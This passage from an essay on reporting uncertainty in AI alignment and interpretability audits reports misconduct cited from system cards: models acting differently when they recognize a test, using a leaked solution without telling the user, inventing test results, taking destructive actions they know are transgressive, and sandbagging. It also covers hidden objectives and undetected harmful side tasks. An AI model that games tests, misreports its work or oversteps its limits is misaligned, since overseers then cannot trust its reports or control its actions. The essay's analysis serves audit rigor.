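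*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends that a multiverse analysis include only settings that fit causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend. It applies this rule to three well-known multiverse analyses in social science. One result still looked fragile, another had looked unstable because of settings that the assumptions ruled out, and the rule reversed the verdict on the third. A multiverse covers only the settings on its list, whereas Angdembay's tipping radius measures the smallest change in a metric that would erase an effect.

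### Errors outside every interval

An interval can be accurate even when the score it describes is compared with the wrong baseline. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) studied explanations that pick out the most important parts of a model's input or reasoning. A common score measures how much the model's answer suffers when those parts are removed. For Llama-70B on one sentiment task, the score was 0.86 out of 1, which looks good. But removing almost anything damaged the answer, so the explanation beat randomly chosen parts only 20% of the time, which a narrow interval around 0.86 would not have revealed.

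Mahale found that a random baseline can mislead too. Among circuits of equal size, those from the search led to conflicting statements less often than random ones (27.5% compared with 42.3%). When circuits were not matched for size, the order reversed (73.2% for the search and 67.7% for random circuits), and the intervals did not overlap. That comparison included random circuits with 1,000 or more edges, which touched every component of the model and so always led to the same statement.

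Errors in code can affect every run in the same way. One of the seven search methods in Mahale's study crashed in all 220 attempts, which made the problem obvious. If it had returned wrong numbers, more runs would have given a narrower interval around those wrong numbers. More data also cannot resolve non-identifiability. Asiaee acknowledges that confidence sequences do not show whether an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

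The audited model may also behave differently when it is being tested. If the budgeting assistant never pushes insurance in 1,000 test conversations, the upper limit on the rate is 0.3%, but only for conversations like the tests. An assistant that recognized the tests could still push insurance on 20% of real customers. The auditor could look for this difference by comparing the test conversations with transcripts from the company's pilot, provided that nothing in the pilot would lead the assistant to treat it as a test.

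## Whether audit reports should carry uncertainty intervals

The argument for printing uncertainty intervals in audit reports has four premises:

- People rely on audit verdicts to make decisions, such as whether to release a model.
- The evidence behind a verdict varies with random draws that have nothing to do with the model.
- Readers cannot tell from a single figure how much it would vary.
- Auditors can measure the variation at an acceptable cost.

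### Whether the premises hold

Audit verdicts inform decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 notes, in its discussion of alignment risk, that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties".

It is less clear how much the interpretability evidence adds. The alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 also drew on pilot use, training data and behavioral tests. Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low and attributed the change to disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Interpretability probably matters most for questions that behavioral tests cannot answer, such as whether a model privately recognized that it was being tested.

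There is strong evidence that results vary for features, labels and circuits, but little evidence that an audit's overall verdict does. An interval is also useful only if the variation is large enough to affect the decision. Suppose the company would withdraw the budgeting assistant if it pushed insurance in more than 5% of conversations. An interval of 3% to 9% would matter because it includes the 5% threshold, while an interval of 25% to 35% would not change the decision.

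Readers need help to see the variation. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight language models by how consistently they recovered the structure of a prompt, then resampled the prompts to test the ranking. The last-place model kept its rank in 99% of the resamples, the top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%. The table of averages alone would have suggested that every rank was equally stable.

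The cost of measuring variation depends on its source. Bootstrapping the documents costs almost nothing because the auditor already has the results. Scoring the labels of 50 features ten times costs a few dollars at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported. Repeating an agent's investigation costs about as much as the first run. Training another SAE on a frontier model could cost more than the rest of the audit, and few auditors could retrain the model itself.

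### Current practice at Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports behavioral and interpretability results differently. For the behavioral audit, two investigator models each worked through about 2,100 scenarios, and the card gives the average scores from these roughly 4,100 investigations with 95% intervals. It does the same for a 904-prompt test of honesty under pressure and for a test of whether the model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed. The interval for the side-task test gives each task equal weight, however many attempts it had.

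The card also qualifies results from small samples. In one test, the files contained the solution to a coding task. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, more often than three earlier models did, but the card notes that these differences are not statistically significant.

The section on model internals has no such figures. It lists ten patterns that an investigator found using a natural language autoencoder, such as leaving out a caveat that the model considered important. It does not give the number of transcripts examined, the number that showed each pattern, or the result of any repeated run, so a reader cannot tell how common each pattern was.

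An interval would have been hard to interpret here. Anthropic ran the investigator on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and took all the activations from an early snapshot of the model, so the share of these transcripts with a given pattern would not estimate how common the pattern is in ordinary use. Simple counts and a second run of the investigator on the same transcripts would still have helped.

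Interpretability findings sometimes appear in the summary that most people read. In the executive summary for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. It adds that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. That sentence does not include how often the analyses found this awareness. By contrast, Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a small drop in the model's election integrity results as "within the margin of error".

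These cards show the practice of one company, and other developers may report their results differently.

### What official documents ask for

According to *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), three official documents each call for documented evidence of what the evaluator measured, how, and with what uncertainty, though none requires a particular academic benchmark. The documents are Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which is binding on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; and China's national standard GB/T 45654.

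On that reading, an auditor who reports a result should also record its uncertainty. It doesn't settle what form the record should take, or whether it must cover an SAE's seed as well as the choice of test questions. Companies also have their own frameworks for meeting such rules. Anthropic, for example, uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for both the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

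### When retraining the tools costs too much

Cost is a serious objection to reporting uncertainty intervals for frontier models. An auditor may have only one SAE for the model and no budget for another. Figures from smaller models are not a substitute, because an SAE's stability can differ greatly even between two layers of the same model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for auditing standards but acknowledges that exhaustive testing of frontier models may be too expensive.

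Training one more SAE would not produce a useful interval either. If the hesitation feature reappeared in it, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the feature appears in at least 5% of SAEs.

An auditor who cannot measure a source of variation can still disclose it. For example, the report can state that the audit used one SAE and that nobody tested other seeds. The auditor can also limit the claim to the effect of removing the particular direction tested. Although training SAEs takes a lot of compute, auditors should still run checks that take little, such as redrawing the questions or the passages used for labeling.

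### When an interval covers only a minor source

A narrow interval can mislead people more than a bare figure. Take the earlier example in which the auditor used SAEs to flag sales pressure, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between SAEs and 40 between conversations. With 400 conversations and one SAE, the standard error from conversations is 2 points, so an interval based on them extends 3.9 points either way. Including the variation between SAEs raises the standard error to

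√(6² + 2²) = 6.3 points

and the interval would have to extend 12.4 points either way. If the auditor printed the narrow interval as a 95% interval for the average over all seeds, it would contain the true value only about 46% of the time.

The usual remedy is to state next to the interval what varied and what stayed fixed. "12%, with an interval of 8% to 16% for new conversations, using one SAE" is accurate, but someone who copies the figure into a summary may drop the qualification. If the auditor has reason to think a fixed step matters more than the one they varied, it is safer to leave the interval out of the summary and describe the larger uncertainty in words.

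### Findings that one example settles

Many audit findings are claims that a system can behave in a certain way. If the budgeting assistant tells a customer that it earns no commission on insurance when it does, one verified transcript proves that it can make this false statement. The finding would hold even if a repeat audit didn't produce the same statement, so it doesn't need an uncertainty interval.

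Interpretability findings often combine an existence claim with a less certain claim. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one version had won decisively "in my runs". The session had no tools for running code, so the transcript alone proves that the model invented the result. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder indicated that the model also knew it was inventing the result, but this second claim depends on a tool known to produce false descriptions. The auditor could test it by sampling more descriptions and by checking how often they indicate fabrication when the model really did run the code.

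An existence claim also doesn't show how common a behavior is, and readers may take a vivid example as typical. Auditors should therefore report how many transcripts they searched to find the example.

Non-findings are different because no single example can establish them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checked random transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging, 500 in biology and chemistry and 300 in cybersecurity. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. At 95% confidence, it would therefore rate at most 0.6% of biology and chemistry transcripts and 1% of cybersecurity transcripts above 1. Anthropic could have reported these limits without further testing, although they account only for the choice of transcripts and not for sandbagging that the grader missed.

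### Interpretability as a source of leads

Some auditors use interpretability only to decide what to test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes its interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Suppose the hesitation feature prompts the auditor to ask about savings, and the assistant then recommends insurance in 30% of its answers. The finding is based on those answers, so it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have suggested the same question. The auditor should put an interval on the 30% and can treat the feature as a lead.

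That reasoning works for a positive finding. But if the search produces no leads, the auditor has no behavioral result to rely on, and the reader needs to know how often the search finds a problem when one exists.

Auditors also use interpretability to check behavioral evidence. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts the analysis of model internals in a section on whether the alignment assessment is reliable, because a clever model might hide its intentions in behavioral tests. The order of the work was also reversed, since behavioral monitoring first selected the transcripts that the investigator then examined. Another behavioral test may not be able to confirm such a result, so the interpretability method's uncertainty carries over to the conclusion.

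### Choosing which variation to report

An auditor can make a result look more stable by choosing what to vary. Three of the four label scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested would reach an ICC of 0.5 with new wordings, but none would with new passages. Their reporting checklist asks for at least one measure of stability, so an auditor could satisfy it by testing new wordings but not new passages.

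The choice can be honest. Sarkar had measured some prompts in more than one round of experiments and needed a rule for combining the results. Switching between two equally defensible rules changed four of the eight rows in the table and moved the overall figure by 7 percentage points. In another analysis, the documentation described a tolerance as relative to the average, while the code treated it as a fixed amount. With repeated runs, 80 of 98 results became stable under one reading and 50 under the other.

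Auditors can limit this freedom by writing down in advance which steps they will repeat and how they will combine the results. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend new draws as the default because they take the fewest resources to repeat and often reveal the most instability. If auditors also publish the results of every run, readers can try other ways of combining them. The plan may still have to change. Li and colleagues registered theirs but reclassified the whole study as exploratory after finding an error in their scoring. Because they had registered the plan, readers could see that it had changed.

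### Defects that no interval covers

*Auditing the Audit* describes in detail errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal. Li and colleagues examined five safety benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter models. They edited the test questions and checked whether a model's score changed only when it should. Rewording a question should make no difference, but changing the concept it tests may reverse the answer. The table shows five kinds of error they found in their own work.

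| Error | What happened | How it could mislead a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Edits with no effect | The scoring program ignored all edits to the answer labels on two benchmarks | The model seems unaffected by formatting |
| Failed extraction | A program could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | Changes in readability look like changes in accuracy |
| Wrong scoring | The program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice | A score of 0.99 looks like fairness but means the opposite |
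| Broken pairing | The bootstrap resampled original and edited questions separately | An estimate of about 9.5 has an interval 26.4 wide |
| Misread measure | Changing a person's demographic group had no effect on the score | The benchmark looks broken, although a fair model should give this result |

Li and colleagues introduced another scoring error while fixing an earlier one. On a test of toxic language, their new program looked up the probabilities of two answer words but received probabilities for only the 50 most likely words. When neither answer was among them, the program chose the more common answer by default, so rewording the questions appeared to have exactly zero effect. They noticed the problem only when they inspected the probabilities themselves.

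An interval can even make a bad result look convincing. They summarized each test with the ratio

change after editing the concept / max(change after formatting, change after rewording, 0.01)

where a value above 1 means that the model reacted more to the concept than to the surface of the question. For one model and benchmark, the ratio was 84.9 with a 95% interval of 44.9 to 99.8. The interval lies far above 1, but the model's original score was not clearly better than chance. The denominator was also only 0.012, close to the minimum that the formula allows, so the ratio was large mainly because the program divided by a tiny number.

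Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone treats such a result as confirmed. They had not fully implemented two of the checks, so none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six. They used 200 questions per benchmark and a single seed, and do not claim that the same errors are common elsewhere. They studied benchmark audits, but similar mistakes could easily occur in interpretability. If the auditor of the budgeting assistant accidentally removed the hesitation feature from a copy of the activations that the model never used, all 400 answers would stay the same, and the bootstrap interval for the effect would run from zero to zero.

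Intervals cannot replace a search for such errors. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a log of every defect found, with eight items for each:

- an identifier and the type of error;
- the date and how someone found it;
- the results affected;
- what a reader would have seen in the published figures;
- whether the error was there from the start or came from a repair;
- the fix, and a test that would have failed before it;
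- the main result before and after the fix;
- whether any part of the problem remains.

This log would help readers judge an audit even without intervals. It can list only the errors that someone found, so a short log may mean that the work was careful or that nobody searched thoroughly for errors.

### The proposed thresholds

Two groups have suggested numerical standards for stability.

| Proposal | Threshold | Justification | Published results |
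|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues, for circuits | Average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets | A tentative suggestion, with no derivation | Average of 0.561 |
| van der Ben and colleagues, for label scores | ICC of at least 0.5 | A 2016 guideline on reliability research by Koo and Li | All four scores fail with new draws |
| van der Ben and colleagues, for top-k lists | Overlap at least twice the chance value | A 2007 paper by Kuncheva on feature selection | Three of the four scores are near chance with new draws |

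Méloux and colleagues call 0.8 a preliminary guideline and want researchers to debate it. They ask researchers to state that the structure of a circuit below 0.8 may be unreliable, but do not propose rejecting the circuit. They also recommend reporting how much the circuit's error varies, testing other settings, and changing the strength of the intervention.

The 0.8 threshold is demanding for large circuits, since two circuits with 100 edges each must share at least 89 of them to reach it. For tiny circuits, it mostly measures whether the edges are identical. Three-edge circuits that differ in one edge score only 0.5, so more than 60% of pairs would have to match exactly for the average to exceed 0.8. Circuits can also meet the threshold without explaining the model well.

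The threshold for top-k lists, twice the overlap expected by chance, is much easier to meet. With 250 features, two top-ten lists would meet it if they shared 0.8 features on average, so an auditor could pass even if nine of the ten features changed from run to run. The problem grows with the number of features. The SAE for the budgeting assistant has 65,000, and two top-20 lists that share only one feature have more than 160 times the overlap expected by chance. For a large SAE, the number of shared features is more informative than the ratio to chance.

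Van der Ben and colleagues present their two thresholds as a minimum for reliable comparisons and accept that a lower ICC may be adequate in some applications. They designed the test for comparing SAEs across papers, and Koo and Li's guideline appeared in a journal of chiropractic medicine. A verdict can be much more or much less stable than the evidence behind it, and nobody has shown that an ICC of 0.5, or the 0.8 cutoff for circuits, separates audits with dependable verdicts from the rest.

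A threshold for audits would have to depend on the decision the audit informs. If the company wants at most a 10% chance of missing a hidden objective, the auditor needs to estimate how often the whole procedure detects hidden objectives in comparable models. Overlap between lists of features, however high, can't replace that estimate.

### Checklists and shared guidelines

The checklist from van der Ben and colleagues also includes the text collection, the rule for selecting passages, the number of draws, and the name and version of the labeling model. These items take little effort to provide, and a second auditor would need them to repeat the work. Sarkar recommends publishing the date as well. Within ten weeks of that study, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody could run it again as specified. An audit that relies on a commercial labeling model could become unrepeatable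 in the same way.

Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform rather than a numerical threshold. Researchers would build it to post replications, negative results and criticisms, and would turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone can challenge. The proposal also suggests tracing each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that if someone found a fault in a public SAE, the platform could alert everyone whose conclusions depended on it.

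Their main example shows why this could reveal problems that intervals miss. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but not comparable, because they used different methods. An interval based on repeated runs of either method would probably not have exposed the conflict.

Some researchers object that fixed standards would discourage new methods, or that working in practice is enough to validate a method. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that researchers still have to define what "works" means and test it under realistic conditions. They also warn that a completed checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and argue that people should not rely on such a system until it has been shown to work in use.

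### A sample entry

The best way to report uncertainty depends on the claim. A rate or effect size should have an interval. A non-finding needs an upper limit on what the search could have missed and a test of whether the search can detect known cases. For a label or verdict, a tally of results from repeated runs is enough. An existence claim needs a verified example and the number of cases searched. Every entry should list the steps the auditor held fixed.

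Here is how this might look for the budgeting assistant, with invented figures. The auditor tested the same *n* = 400 questions before and after removing the hesitation direction. The removal stopped the insurance recommendation in *b* = 80 answers and introduced one in *c* = 8, a net drop of 18 percentage points. Because the questions are paired, the standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(88 − 12.96) / 400 = 2.2 points

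| | Finding | Non-finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Removing the direction labeled "overcoming a customer's hesitation" reduces insurance recommendations. | The audit found no sign that the assistant recognizes tests. |
| **Evidence** | On 400 random pilot questions about savings, the rate fell from 30% to 12%. | A search of SAE features flagged none of 300 random test conversations. |
| **Uncertainty** | The drop is 18 points, with a 95% interval of 14 to 22 for new questions. | The search would flag at most 1% of such conversations, at 95% confidence. |
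| **Comparison** | Removing each of 20 random directions reduced the rate by 3 points at most. | The search flagged 14 of 20 conversations that openly mentioned a test (70%, interval 48% to 85%). |
| **Repeats** | Nine of ten new labelings gave the same meaning. Eight of ten complete agent runs reported a hidden objective. | Five searches with newly drawn labeling passages flagged nothing in the same 300 conversations. |
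| **Held fixed** | One checkpoint, one SAE and one layer | One checkpoint, one SAE and one layer |
| **Defects** | The first version of the code removed nothing. The auditor fixed it and reran every question. | None found |
| **Conclusion** | The direction contributes to the recommendations in this checkpoint. Other directions may contribute too. | If the search catches 48% of cases, the assistant could recognize about 2% of tests. The true figure could be higher if unspoken recognition is harder to detect. |
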